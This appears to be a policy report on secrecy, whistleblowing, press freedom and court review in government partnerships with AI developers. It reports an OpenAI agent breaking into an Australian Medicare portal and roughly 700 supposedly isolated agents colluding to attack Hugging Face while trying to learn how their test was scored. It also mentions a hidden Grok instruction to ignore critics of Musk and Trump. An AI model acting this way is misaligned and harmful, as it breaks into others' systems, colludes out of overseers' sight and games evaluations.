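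There is a strong case for keeping some information secret, such as a model's weights. Training methods can be valuable too, because a rival with a detailed account of one can skip the experiments needed to develop it. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere, who gave top priority to a national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Their report discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but few companies could defend themselves alone against a determined foreign state.

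Still, much of what the public needs to know would be of little use to a thief. People can better hold a developer to account if they know that a model exists, roughly what it can do, what has gone wrong with it and how the government uses it. Developers can disclose all this without publishing the weights or the training methods. News of a breakthrough may prompt rivals to speed up, however, and a report of an unfixed security flaw would help attackers, though developers could often fix the flaw before publishing the report.

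### How OpenAI told Australia about a breach

Companies also keep secrets when no government asks them to. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent found a way to make the server run its instructions without an account or password. It reached four government systems in all. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

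OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

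The breach was a deep secret for those 29 days because the Australian government had not detected it, so officials had no reason to question OpenAI or check the portal. Officials were also slow to act once they knew. Staff at Services Australia read the email on 11 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

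OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs, which suggests that the agent was in internal use at the time. The company began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a separate incident between 11 and 13 July.

The Hugging Face attack became public much faster because the victim detected it. The company disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organizations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

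METR could hardly have established this without OpenAI's records, so OpenAI deserves some credit. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, which left OpenAI with less to gain from silence. In the Australian case, OpenAI decided when the victim found out.

California has required frontier developers to report some serious incidents to the state since January 2026. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Australian breach would probably not have qualified. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

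### What protects staff who speak out

If neither a company nor the government discloses a problem, the public may depend on an employee, as it did on Mark Klein and Edward Snowden. OpenAI once asked departing staff to agree not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, and the company dropped the condition after press reports. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for more protection. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

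Federal law protects some AI employees, such as those who report securities fraud or misconduct on government contracts, but there is no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect staff who tell federal officials, Congress or their own managers about a serious danger, even if the company had broken no law. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

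California's law already protects some reports of dangers that are not illegal. Frontier developers may not punish certain employees for warning the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. But the law covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who learned that an agency was using a model to monitor peaceful protesters would probably have to rely on an older state law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. Neither law clearly protects an employee who goes to a newspaper.

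The same engineer would have fewer people to tell if they held a security clearance. Giving classified information to a reporter, or to California's attorney general without federal approval, could be a crime. The lawful channels are mainly inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. Since 1988, Congress has required government secrecy agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights, but those rights do not cover disclosing classified information to the public.

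An agency could also revoke the engineer's clearance, which would usually end their work on the project. The law forbids agencies to do this in retaliation for a lawful report, but appeals stay within the executive branch. Courts have rarely examined the reasons for clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

Employees of ordinary defence contractors can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting misconduct to the right officials. Contractors' employees who work for intelligence agencies lack that protection and must rely on a separate law that the executive branch enforces itself. They can still go to an inspector general, but the current inspectors general know that President Trump dismissed many of their predecessors in 2025.

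## Press freedom and control of the channels of information

An employee who gets no answer from managers or inspectors may go to a reporter, as Edward Snowden did. A close partnership between the government and AI developers could make such sources afraid to talk, stop stories before publication, or influence the AI assistants and platforms through which readers find the news. Plenty of evidence already shows that officials pressure sources, although most of it comes from disputes that have little to do with AI.

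### Leak prosecutions

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to someone with no right to receive it. Courts do not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Prosecutors rarely used the act against journalists' sources until Barack Obama's presidency, when they brought roughly eight such cases, more than under all earlier presidents combined.

The wording of the US Espionage Act could cover reporters, but no court has convicted a conventional journalist under it for publishing secrets. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence documents. Because he took a plea deal, no higher court decided whether the Constitution protects a publisher in his position.

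In the most important current case, prosecutors accuse Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor with a Top Secret clearance, of leaking to Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson. He faces five counts of transmitting defence information and one of keeping it, as Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026) reports. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 22 February 2027. In October 2026 the FBI arrested another contractor for allegedly leaking to someone who posted classified information to an online publication, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026).

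The government has a real interest in such cases. Prosecutors say Perez-Lugones disclosed current military movements, which could endanger troops. But the same law would apply to an engineer with a clearance who told a reporter that a classified AI system was being misused. An engineer who reveals only a company's secrets usually risks being fired and sued. As more AI work becomes classified, more of reporters' sources will risk prison.

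### The search of a reporter's home

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents investigating Perez-Lugones searched Natanson's home and took her phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a recorder and an exercise watch. It was the first search of a journalist's home in a national-security leak case, according to *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Agents reportedly told Natanson that she was not the target. But in the previous year she had received information from more than 1,200 confidential sources, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the case.

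The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 generally forbids officials to search for or seize a journalist's work materials, so they usually have to subpoena specific documents, which lets the journalist challenge the request before handing anything over. Prosecutors did not mention this law when they applied for the warrant. Magistrate Judge William Porter, who approved it, later wrote that the omission "seriously undermined" his confidence in them. In a separate lawsuit, the journalist Tim Burke is challenging a secret search of his email and Twitter accounts, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ’s secret search of journalist’s accounts omitted press law* reports that the government also failed to mention the law when it sought that search.

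The Justice Department wanted its own "filter team", lawyers separate from the prosecutors, to sort through Natanson's devices. Porter ruled in February that he would review them himself. He wrote that letting the department do it would leave "the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge bars government from ‘wholesale’ search of Washington Post reporter’s seized devices* (2026).

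Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld Porter's decision on 4 May. He noted in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that perhaps only a handful of documents were relevant to the investigation and more than a thousand were not. The government is allowed to have the relevant ones, and Natanson gets back the rest.

The ruling leaves a gap, because the Privacy Protection Act does not protect journalists whom the government has probable cause to suspect of certain crimes, including receiving defence information. The government did not claim that Natanson was such a suspect, but at a hearing in the contractor's case, a prosecutor said she had "a willingness to accept classified and national defense information". In a future case, prosecutors could name the reporter as a suspect and argue that the Act does not apply.

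### Records held by technology companies

Officials can also look for journalists' sources without contacting the journalists. In a different leak investigation, the Justice Department obtained an order for 18 months of journalists' LinkedIn records, showing whom they had contacted. A second order barred LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, from telling the journalists or their employer. The journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time, and fewer than 5 per cent appeared relevant to the investigation, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*. The records could therefore have exposed sources for more than 900 unrelated stories.

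LinkedIn challenged both orders. On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously told the lower court to narrow the demand and reconsider the ban on telling anyone about it, but did not cancel the demand (Boston 25 News, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*).

The order kept the journalists from knowing about the demand, so they could not defend themselves, and their sources depended on a technology company's willingness to go to court. An AI developer could be in the same position if a reporter had used its chatbot to organize notes or transcribe interviews. A developer that relied on the government for contracts and licences would have more to lose by objecting.

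### The Pentagon's press rules

In October 2025 the Pentagon introduced rules under which reporters could lose their passes as "security risks" if they sought information from staff not authorized to provide it. Many news organizations, including Fox News, refused to sign. The New York Times sued in December, and in March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman struck down parts of the policy because asking officials questions is a normal part of reporting.

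The Pentagon then closed the area where reporters worked and barred them from the building without an official escort. Friedman ruled on 9 April that the Pentagon had only "invoked slightly different language" (Blackburn, 2026, *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*). An appeals panel suspended that decision by two votes to one. The Times sued again, Friedman blocked the escort rule in June, and the appeals court restored it in July, again by two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had applied the rule "neutrally and evenhandedly" (TheWrap, *Pentagon's Escort Policy for Journalists Temporarily Reinstated By Court*).

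The media escort rule was still in force when the court heard full arguments on 16 November. One judge said the Pentagon had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid, 2026, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*).

Officials may be less willing to talk to a reporter when an escort is present, though the reporter can still call them at home. The Pentagon says leaks have fallen since it introduced the policy, according to CBS News' *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule*. If so, the policy may have protected some military secrets and also silenced some officials who wanted to reveal misconduct. Because the Pentagon is a major buyer of AI, the policy could affect what the public learns about how the military uses it.

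### Why the Pentagon Papers ruling protects publication

Officials who cannot identify a journalist's source may try to stop the story instead. A prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance. American courts distrust it more than punishment after publication because it prevents readers from judging the material for themselves.

In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing parts of a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, which Daniel Ellsberg, a former official, had copied. President Nixon's administration persuaded a court to halt the series temporarily. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled for the Times by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Its unsigned opinion held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint.

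The nine justices each wrote separately, so the exact test is uncertain. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government could not show this for a history that covered events only up to 1968. Some justices stressed that Congress had not authorized an order blocking publication, and Justice Byron White suggested that the government might still prosecute the newspapers afterward.

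### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March Judge Robert Warren forbade publication.

Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case because Congress had expressly allowed the government to seek such orders for nuclear secrets, and because the article contained technical information that he thought readers did not need for an informed debate about nuclear weapons. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

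The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. *The Progressive* published the article soon afterwards. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so *United States v. Progressive* is a weak precedent. It still shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when officials describe a technical danger he has little ability to assess.

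### What this means for reporting on AI

Most of the important reporting on AI resembles the Pentagon Papers because it informs voters about what powerful institutions have done. Examples include stories about a contract, a surveillance programme or an AI agent that broke into a government website. A newspaper that published instructions for making a dangerous virus or a model's weights would be much closer to Judge Warren's 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. But AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so the government would have to rely on broader powers, as it did unsuccessfully in 1971.

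Some stories would fall between these two cases. A reporter might need to describe a serious security flaw to show that a developer had ignored it. A careful newspaper could leave out the details until the developer fixed the flaw, but officials might argue that even a general account would help attackers. Judges who regard AI as a "black box", as Judge Neomi Rao did in Anthropic's case, might accept that argument too readily.

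Officials can also prevent publication without asking for a ban, by seizing a reporter's material. In Natanson's case, the government argued that it had not restrained her speech because she remained free to write. Trenga replied that seizing all her notes, drafts and source material "would appear to fall within the established contours" of prior restraint. If other courts agree, reporters would have a constitutional defence against broad seizures that does not depend on the Privacy Protection Act.

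### When officials lean on the company that carries the speech

A government may not need a court order to remove information if it can get the company that carries it to agree. Pressuring companies in this way is called jawboning. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Apple said it had received information from law enforcement about safety risks. In 2016 Apple had refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. By 2025 it wanted relief from Trump's tariffs, though this does not prove that it gave in for that reason.

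Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade companies, but they may not coerce them. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. Maria Vullo, New York's top insurance regulator, had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped working with the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the NRA's right to free speech. To identify coercion, judges should consider the official's power over the company, the wording and tone of the request, whether it mentioned consequences, and whether the company took it as a threat. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

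A month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* showed how hard it can be for users to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's efforts to persuade platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing to sue, which requires a concrete personal injury. They could not show that a particular official had probably caused a platform to restrict their posts, because the platforms had their own reasons to restrict posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The Court did not decide whether the officials' efforts amounted to coercion.

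If officials threatened an AI developer, it could sue, as Anthropic did when it claimed retaliation. A newspaper would find it much harder to sue if a chatbot stopped citing its stories after an official privately called the developer. The newspaper might never learn about the call, and even if it did, the developer could have changed the model for other reasons.

### The order on neutral models

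On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A developer that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

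Supporters have good reasons to want neutral models in government. An agency serves citizens of every party, and like any customer it can decide what to buy. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes when asked for pictures of them. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall also found in 2025 that both Republicans and Democrats perceived most leading models as leaning left on many political questions.

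The order also claims not to interfere with the private market, and it lets developers comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. This disclosure could help users as well as the government.

But the order itself is not politically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma", along with ideas such as systemic racism, and gives no examples from the political right. The officials who interpret it report to the president, and a cautious developer might have its model avoid any answer that could anger them.

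Critics also worry that the order could affect models used outside government. A separate version for government is expensive to build and test, so a developer might instead change the version everyone uses. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for, which could give developers a defence. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the order has changed consumer models, because developers adjust them often and for many reasons.

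Developers can change what a model tells people about politicians. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owned xAI and was then a senior adviser to Trump. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Users could find it because Grok would reveal the text it was in, but a similar bias introduced through training would be much harder to spot.

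### How many people get news through AI

AI was still a minor source of news in 2025, the latest year these surveys cover. The Pew Research Center found in August that 9 per cent of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75 per cent never did, while 53 per cent got news from social media at least sometimes. The Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries and territories found that 7 per cent of people, and 15 per cent of those under 25, used chatbots for news each week.

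These figures understate AI's reach, because search engines now show AI summaries to people who never open a chatbot. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused this difference, since they may appear for simpler questions. But if they do reduce clicks, news organizations could lose readers and the income that pays for investigations.

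In a 2025 study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 AI answers about the news and found a significant problem in 45 per cent, most often with sources. These findings raise concerns about accuracy, but they are not evidence of government influence.

In a test around the 2026 elections, Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, according to *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records* (Tameez, 2026). A biased assistant could still influence voters without endorsing anyone, for example by leaving out a scandal.

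### What still works

News organizations have often won in court. In September 2026 Trump banned more than 70 CNN, MS NOW and Politico journalists from the White House. On 13 October Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, blocked the ban until a full trial, according to KJZZ's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now* (2026). He rejected the government's national-security argument because Trump had publicly said he disliked the outlets' coverage. The government is appealing.

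Other cases ended before a ruling. In June, the Justice Department withdrew subpoenas to Washington Post and Wall Street Journal reporters after the newspapers secretly challenged them (Stelter and Rabinowitz, 2026, *Trump's DOJ withdrew subpoenas targeting Washington Post and WSJ reporters*). Trump had handed the acting attorney general a stack of articles marked "Treason". None of the reporters had to testify, but the department could issue the subpoenas again. It has also subpoenaed Matthew Cole, a freelance journalist with fewer resources than either newspaper, who is fighting the subpoena (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026, *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation*).

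Winning a case like Natanson's takes time and money. Nearly four months after the search, she still did not have her devices back. Even though she won, a source who has read about the case may stay silent. Local newspapers and freelancers may not be able to afford a similar case.

Reporters have continued to uncover how governments and AI developers work together. In 2026 they revealed that Claude was used in the Maduro operation, that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and that the response to the Medicare breach was slow. Reporters can still seek information from rival companies, contractors, former employees and foreign governments. If AI were developed in a single secret project, they would have fewer people to ask, and more of those people could go to prison for answering.

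## Why courts often cannot review secret programmes

The news organizations that won cases against the government could usually show a judge exactly what officials had done to them. People who only suspect that a secret programme has affected them are in a much weaker position.

Imagine a nurse in Ohio who organizes protests and often emails relatives in Lebanon. She reads that a federal agency pays an AI company to search messages and other records and score people as possible security risks. She thinks the company has probably scored her, so she sues it and the agency for violating her constitutional rights. Neither will confirm that it has a profile of her.

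### Proving that the system profiled her

Before a federal court considers whether the programme is legal, the nurse must show that she has standing. She must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that she can trace to the programme and that a court order could remedy.

The leading case on secret surveillance is the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued on the day Section 702 became law because they believed some of the people they spoke to abroad were likely targets. An appeals court let the case proceed because it thought interception was reasonably likely, but the Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that five things would have to happen before the plaintiffs were injured. The government would have to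 target their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, win the secret court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and pick up the plaintiffs' own messages among them.

The plaintiffs also said they were already avoiding some calls and emails, and would have to travel to meet people in person. Alito replied that they could not "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid something that might never happen. He relied on *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Court rejected a suit by people who said the Army's surveillance of civilians discouraged them from speaking freely. Under these rulings, the nurse could not establish standing by saying that she has stopped writing to her relatives.

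The government could tell the judge privately whether it has a profile of the person suing, but Alito rejected a similar suggestion because a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance just by filing a lawsuit. Even if the judge kept the answer secret, the decision to continue or dismiss the case would reveal it. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought common sense was enough to conclude that the government would intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' messages.

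A leaked document could prove that the company had scored the nurse, but a court might still not hear her case. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages for the error, because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses and kept the rest in its own files. The nurse could argue that reading her messages was an invasion of privacy in itself, but a score that nobody had used might not count as an injury.

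People have a better chance of getting a court to review a secret list when it affects them visibly. Yonas Fikre sued after the government put him on its No Fly List. Officials later took him off the list and argued that this ended the case, but in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let it continue because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. If the AI system had kept the nurse off a plane, she could show an injury much more easily.

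### Suing a company for breaking constitutional limits

The nurse's claim against the company faces a separate problem. The Constitution's limits on searches and on punishing speech apply to a private company only if a court finds "state action", meaning that the law treats the company's conduct as the government's own. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court gave three examples: the company performs a function that traditionally only governments perform, the government compels it to take a particular action, or the two act jointly.

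A government contract, a licence or heavy regulation does not by itself make a private company subject to the constitutional limits on government. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled that an electricity company could cut off a customer without the hearing the Constitution might have required of a government, even though the state regulated the company closely and had given it at least a partial monopoly.

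The result in the nurse's case would depend on details she probably cannot see. If the agency told the company whom to score and what to look for, she could argue that they acted jointly. Her argument would be much weaker if the company had already scored millions of people for banks and the agency bought a copy of the scores. She could still sue the agency for using them, but it might defend the purchase the same way agencies have defended buying data from brokers.

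Proving state action would not necessarily win her any money. The Supreme Court ruled in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) that people cannot claim damages directly under the Constitution from a private company working for the federal government. She could ask the court to stop the programme, or sue under a privacy law if one covered it. But Congress can take away claims under privacy laws, as it did in 2008 with claims by customers of AT&T and other carriers.

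### Evidence that only the government can release

Suppose the nurse gets past these barriers and asks for the documents that describe how the system works. The government can refuse by invoking the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the relevant department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but no degree of need can override a valid claim.

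*Reynolds* began in 1948, when a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia on a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, and three widows sued. The Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the trial judge. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report, and the widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

About fifty years later, a victim's daughter obtained the report, which the Air Force had since declassified. It revealed no military secrets, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (2005). *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling based on false record* reports that the families said it showed that the secret equipment had nothing to do with the crash, and blamed mistakes by the base commander, mechanics and crew. They accused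 the Air Force of lying and asked the courts to reopen the case.

The government replied that papers that look trivial now might have been sensitive in the 1950s. In *Herring v. US* (2005), an appeals court refused to reopen the case because the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as truthful. The crash report is therefore only weak evidence that officials lied, but it is a strong reason for judges to read a document before they agree to keep it secret.

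Only the government can invoke or give up the privilege, so the nurse could not overcome it by persuading the company to cooperate. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantanamo Bay prisoner whom the CIA had held and tortured, tried to question two former CIA contractors for a criminal investigation in Poland. The government was not a party to his request but intervened to block it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* explains.

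The Supreme Court ruled for the government in March 2022, although newspapers and official inquiries had already described a secret CIA prison in Poland. Breyer wrote that the contractors' testimony could damage the CIA's secret relationships with foreign authorities, according to ABA Journal's *Sotomayor and Gorsuch dissent in SCOTUS decision blocking information*. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that nothing suggested making the government acknowledge "what the world already knows to be true" would cause further harm, Courthouse News reported. The nurse could face the same problem if reporters had described the AI system in detail but no official had confirmed it existed.

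A day later, the Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga*. Three Muslim men in California said the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets judges privately examine secret surveillance evidence and decide whether the surveillance was legal. An appeals court had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege, but the justices unanimously disagreed. Amy Howe, in *Government can invoke state secrets privilege in lawsuit alleging unlawful surveillance*, calls the ruling narrow because it left larger questions about the act for later. Still, it removed what might have been the nurse's best way around the privilege.

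The privilege can also end a whole lawsuit against a company. In 2010 an appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a case against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning flights that took CIA prisoners to countries where they were tortured. The majority thought that Jeppesen could not defend itself without a serious risk of revealing secrets. A lawsuit against an AI company that had analysed data for an intelligence agency could be dismissed for the same reason.

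Standing requirements and secrecy can together keep a case alive for years without a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal. The AT&T customers who sued the NSA in *Jewel* in 2008 lost in 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. The lower courts had ruled that the customers could not prove standing with the evidence available to them.

### What the secret surveillance court reviews

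One court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, does see secret programmes. The chief justice chooses eleven federal judges to serve on it part-time. Usually only government lawyers appear before it, and the people the government wants to monitor do not know about the hearing. The nurse could not attend, and the court might never hear about her case. It mainly reviews the collection of communications and the rules for searching them, so an agency might not need the court's approval to analyse purchased data with an AI system.

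Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it approves nearly everything. Between 1979 and 2012, it turned down only 11 of almost 34,000 final applications. Its defenders reply that the government often changes or withdraws an application after the judges object to a draft. Figures for 2025 from the Justice Department (2026) support them. The court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and changed only eight of the orders. But officials must normally submit a draft at least a week in advance, and the count of drafts, which also includes physical searches, looks quite different:

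| What happened to proposed applications in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The court changed or refused about 39 per cent of what the government first asked for. This figure does not show how much the changes mattered, since a modification could be a small correction or a real limit on what officials may collect. It also covers individual applications, while under Section 702 the court approves general rules for a programme with hundreds of thousands of targets.

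A high approval rate is more worrying when judges hear only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four. They had no easy way of knowing what the FBI had left out, and Page could not correct the errors because he did not know about the applications.

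Congress partly addressed this in 2015 by creating a panel of outside advisers with security clearances. The court must generally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It must report its appointments and any such findings, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. Advisers can argue for privacy, but they do not represent the person under surveillance and cannot appeal on that person's behalf.

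These advisers have still made a difference. In 2018 they argued that the FBI had to record which of its Section 702 searches were for Americans. The court agreed, and a higher secret court upheld the ruling in 2019. These records made it possible to measure the later fall in those searches.

In March 2026 the court also objected to the agencies' search filters. It ordered them to rebuild the filters but authorized another year of collection, according to IBTimes UK. The nurse could not use the ruling in her own case, because the government had kept it secret.

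### Whether judges should defer to the government

Judges have good reasons to be cautious about disclosing secrets. They seldom have training in intelligence work and may not see why a harmless-looking fact would help an enemy. If the agency had to explain which messages raised a person's score, for example, a real spy could learn what to avoid writing. Some mistakes also cannot be corrected on appeal, such as wrongly releasing the name of an informant who is then killed.

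But the agency that claims secrecy may also be the one accused of breaking the law. Louis Fisher (2007), a specialist in the separation of powers, objected to courts automatically accepting such an agency's secrecy claims. Officials can exaggerate the danger of disclosure without lying, because they may be blamed for a harmful disclosure but rarely for keeping too much secret. Erwin Griswold, who argued for the government in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any sign that publishing the papers had threatened national security.

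Criminal cases suggest that judges could handle more secrets in civil cases than they do now. Under a 1980 law, judges in criminal cases review classified evidence privately and can replace it with a summary. If a fair trial is impossible without the secret, the government may have to drop charges. In the nurse's civil case, secrecy would harm her case rather than the government's, so officials have less reason to look for a safe way to disclose the evidence. Because judges lack expertise, they should have expert advisers with clearances, but they should still read the documents.

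### If the company does not want to sue

Anthropic had almost none of the nurse's problems when it challenged the Pentagon. It knew the government had acted against it, it could estimate its losses, and officials had announced their decisions publicly. Within seven months, two courts had ruled on whether the designations were legal.

A company can lose this advantage if its contract is secret. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim by a Civil War spy's estate for his unpaid wages, because the case would have revealed a secret agreement. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, it declined to decide part of the case because doing so could expose secrets, and left both sides in the position they were in before the suit. An AI developer with a classified contract might therefore find it hard to sue over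 the work that most needed review.

Even a company that can sue may not be able to argue for the people affected. A secret review court let Yahoo defend its customers' constitutional rights in 2008, but in 2017 a judge in Seattle refused to let Microsoft do the same. A company may also choose not to sue because it wants to keep the government's business. Losing bidders can challenge a contract, but they would argue that the agency should have bought from them. A developer owned by the government would be unlikely to sue it.

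Officials still take seriously the possibility that companies will resist. In November 2026, according to Banner and Backbone, Jay Clayton told Congress to renew Section 702 soon so that internet companies would not refuse to comply.

If no company sues, a criminal trial may be the best remaining chance of an open ruling, because the government must tell defendants when it plans to use evidence from Section 702 surveillance against them. The government assured the Supreme Court of this requirement in *Clapper*, but it did not notify defendants when the evidence came only indirectly from Section 702 until later in 2013.

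Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident arrested in 2011 for trying to support terrorists, received his notice in 2014, after pleading guilty. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a judge decided that the FBI had generally needed a warrant to search for his messages in the Section 702 data. But she let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

The nurse will probably never receive such a notice. If the AI system gave her a low score, or if officials used a high score only to watch her more closely, there would be no trial.

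## Whether Congress, the states and voters can hold the partnership to account

When no court will rule on a secret programme, members of Congress or state officials may still stop it, and voters can replace them if they do not try. But elections work this way only if voters know what the government did, can tell who was responsible, and have someone else to vote for.

After 2001, voters lacked some of what they needed to hold the government and phone companies to account for warrantless wiretapping. In November 2004 they re-elected President Bush without knowing that he had authorized it. The New York Times had drafted the story before the election but held it back for more than a year at the government's request. By 2008 voters knew about the programme, but both main presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported the law that gave the phone companies immunity for their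 part in it.

Accountability also depends partly on voters knowing who is responsible. In 1993 political scientists G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared elections in 19 industrialized democracies and found that voters punished governments for a weak economy mainly where it was clear who was in charge.

### What voters can learn about the AI partnership

The public knows a fair amount about some of the government's dealings with AI developers. Anthropic's refusal became front-page news, and anyone can read the White House Accord. Voters know much less about what agencies do with AI models on classified networks.

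Responsibility is often unclear even when the facts come out. If a model wrongly flagged thousands of people as security risks, the agency could blame the developer, the developer could say the agency misused the model, and members of Congress could say nobody told them. Voluntary arrangements such as the Accord make this worse. Congress never voted on the Accord, so its members have no voting record on it to defend.

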